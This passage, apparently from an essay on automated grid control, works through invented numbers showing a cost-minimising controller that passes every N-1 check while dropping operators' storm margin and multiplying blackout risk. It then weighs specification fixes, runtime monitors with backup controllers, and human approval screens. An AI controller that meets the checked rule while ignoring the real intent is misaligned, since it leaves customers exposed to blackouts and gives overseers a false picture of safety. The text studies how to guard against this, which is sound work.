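Suppose three identical lines connect A to B. Each can carry 100 MW continuously or 150 MW for 15 minutes. Two of them share a corridor but stand on separate towers, and the third takes another route. The contingency list includes the loss of each line alone, but not the loss of both corridor lines at once. Customers at B use 260 MW, and power costs $20 per megawatt-hour at A and $60 at B, as before.

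Under preventive N-1, A can send 200 MW, because any two lines can carry that much indefinitely. Experienced operators send that much in calm weather. In storms, they reduce the transfer to 150 MW out of habit, although no rule requires this. If both corridor lines then fail, the third carries 150 MW, and B's stations, which can add 4 MW a minute, reduce its load to 100 MW in 12.5 minutes. At 200 MW, the third line would exceed its short-term rating and disconnect, and B would black out.

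A controller that minimises cost subject to N-1 sends 200 MW all the time. Assume that both corridor lines fail together once in 20 years, and that 90% of these failures happen during 100 stormy hours a year. Assume also that a blackout lasts eight hours and costs $10,000 for each megawatt-hour customers lose, which comes to $20.8 million per blackout.

| | Operators | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer in calm weather | 200 MW | 200 MW |
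| Transfer in storms | 150 MW | 200 MW |
| Meets N-1 at all times? | Yes | Yes |
| Blackouts from losing both corridor lines | One in 200 years | One in 20 years |
| Extra cost of power | $200,000 a year | None |
| Expected blackout damage | $104,000 a year | $1,040,000 a year |

The controller saves $200,000 a year on power but adds $936,000 a year in expected damage and makes blackouts from this cause ten times as frequent. A verifier that checked both ways of running the grid against N-1 would find no difference between them.

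As in the earlier storm example, the caution is worthwhile only in bad weather. The numbers here are invented, and the size of the effect on real grids depends on how much margin operators leave and when.

### Ways to keep the margin

The simplest remedy is to write the margin into the specification. A rule that limited the transfer to 150 MW in storms would reproduce the operators' habit, if engineers knew about the habit and could define a storm. They could look for such habits in past operating data by comparing flows with limits in different conditions. They would then have to separate deliberate caution from margins that existed only because power at A was expensive that day.

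Adding expected damage to the objective, as GARPUR's criterion does, would let the controller work out the margin itself. In a stormy hour, the expected damage at 200 MW is $9,360, more than the $2,000 it costs to reduce the transfer. In a calm hour, it is about $12. The controller would therefore choose the same transfers as the operators. But it would need reasonable estimates of how often the lines fail together, and it would still ignore any combination of failures that nobody had included.

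Ammann's thesis also describes a system with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. The monitor watches for signs that the grid has left the conditions covered by the proof, and the backup takes over if it has. For this to work, the main controller must keep the grid in states that the backup can handle. If $K$ is the set of those states, the requirement is

$$\text{for every } c \in C: \quad F(s,u,c) \in K$$

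This still depends on the contingency list. With three lines, a monitor that reacted only after both corridor lines had failed would act too late, because the third line would already be over its short-term rating. A monitor that detected an approaching storm could hand over to a backup that sends 150 MW, but B's stations would need 12.5 minutes to make up the difference. The Iberian cascade cut Spain off from its neighbours in less than half a minute, so a backup would sometimes have to act long before anyone could be sure it was needed.

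Human approval keeps the operators' judgment in the process. NESO, Britain's system operator, is exploring AI as decision support in its control room, according to its *AI First design discovery and prototyping*. But if a controller produced a new plan every five minutes, an operator would have to approve 288 a day, and most would look fine. A screen that showed only "N-1 secure" would give the operator no reason to reject the 200 MW transfer. A more useful screen would show that operators normally send 150 MW in such weather, and what would happen if both corridor lines failed.

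Operators' rejections could also improve the specification. If operators kept reducing the transfer before storms and recorded why, engineers could turn the explanation into a rule and test it against past failures. Ammann's thesis includes research on helping people express knowledge that is tacit or spread across several organisations. For a grid, that would mean asking operators which secure plans they would refuse to run.
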